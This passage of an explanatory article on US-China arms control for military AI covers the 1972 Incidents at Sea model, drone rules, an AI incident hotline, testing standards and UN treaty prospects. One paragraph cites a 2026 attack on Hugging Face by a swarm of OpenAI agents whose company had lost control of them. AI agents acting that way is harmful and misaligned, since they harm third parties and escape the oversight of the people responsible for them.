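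The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build. It had no inspectors and needed none, because any sailor on deck could see and photograph a violation. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to go through complaints, even when relations between their governments were terrible. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet waters.

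The United States and China signed a non-binding memorandum on encounters between their ships in 2014 and added rules for aircraft in 2015. The results have been poorer than with the Soviet Union. China suspended the regular naval safety talks in August 2022 in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Chinese officials, who would rather American forces stayed away from China's coast, have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. An American would answer that these are international waters, where American ships will sail with or without rules.

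Rules for uncrewed craft could follow the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021. The rules might require a drone to carry a beacon marking it as uncrewed, and to turn away if it loses contact with its operator. They could also specify who may recover a drone that breaks down, which would have helped in 2016, when Chinese sailors seized an American drone.

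The American and Soviet negotiators never settled on a minimum distance between ships and left it to captains' judgment. That part of the old agreement would not work for drones, because their software would need a number, such as 500 metres. A fixed distance might be an advantage, since a drone following the rule would never move closer to show off, as a captain might.

### Which proposals could be checked?

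Other proposals deal with different fears, and the rival could observe compliance with some much more easily than with others:

| Proposal | Fear it would reduce | Could the rival check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules for uncrewed craft** | A drone's mistake is the start of an attack | Mostly, with radar and cameras |
| **Hotline for AI incidents** | A runaway AI system is acting on a government's orders | Drills would show whether anyone answers, but not whether they tell the truth |
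| **Shared testing standards** | The rival is fielding systems that don't work reliably | Yes for commercial models on sale, hardly at all for weapons |
| **Agreed definitions and acceptable uses** | Each side means something different by human control | Written rules could be compared, but not practice |
| **UN treaty on autonomous weapons** | Restraint would leave a country behind every other army | Not without inspections that no major power has offered |

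A hotline would have been useful if the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government was behind the attack. If Washington had called to admit that a company had lost control of its agents, Beijing would have had some reason to believe it, because the admission would have been embarrassing. But the channel agreed in September seems to be for incidents involving AI models, and its main American advocate has been the treasury secretary. It may be of little help to a captain whose drone has just disappeared, which is why the separate military memorandum matters.

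A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Summits are valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents, as Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office.

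Testing standards could help with the problem that AI weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, a weakness identified in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan, 2025). The two countries could agree, for example, that a targeting system must pass trials in fog, under jamming and among civilian ships. They could compare methods but would keep the results secret, because the results would show an enemy the conditions in which a weapon fails. China may resist standards that Bessent presents as American values for the rest of the world.

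Experts from the two countries have been drafting proposals side by side. In September 2026 Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese view of steps towards agreeing on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The same dialogue had already produced a pair of essays, both titled *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with Sisson writing from the American side and Xiao from the Chinese side. Xiao listed export controls, investment screening and Washington's talk of "winning the AI race" among the sources of Chinese distrust. Because officials can disown whatever they dislike, paired drafting can show which ideas both governments might accept at little political risk, but it also leaves both governments uncommitted.

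The easiest promise to extend is the one about nuclear weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi bring in other nuclear powers and ask their governments to work out how to implement and verify the pledge. Verification would be extremely difficult, since no country will let a rival examine its launch systems. But it matters less for nuclear weapons than for drones, because countries have less temptation to cheat.

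A UN treaty is the most ambitious of these ideas and the least likely to come soon. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so any participant can block a text. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, again called for a ban, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). China wants the UN to lead on military AI, while Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

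Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded at Tsinghua in the summer of 2026 that a global convention was unrealistic for now. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss would like the United States and China to consider a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Whether anyone could check compliance would depend on the threshold. Radar would reveal a breach of a limit on how many armed drones may fly together near Taiwan, but not of a limit on how freely their software may choose targets. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel who spoke at the same event, wanted the two countries to lead in writing the rules instead of waiting for Europe.
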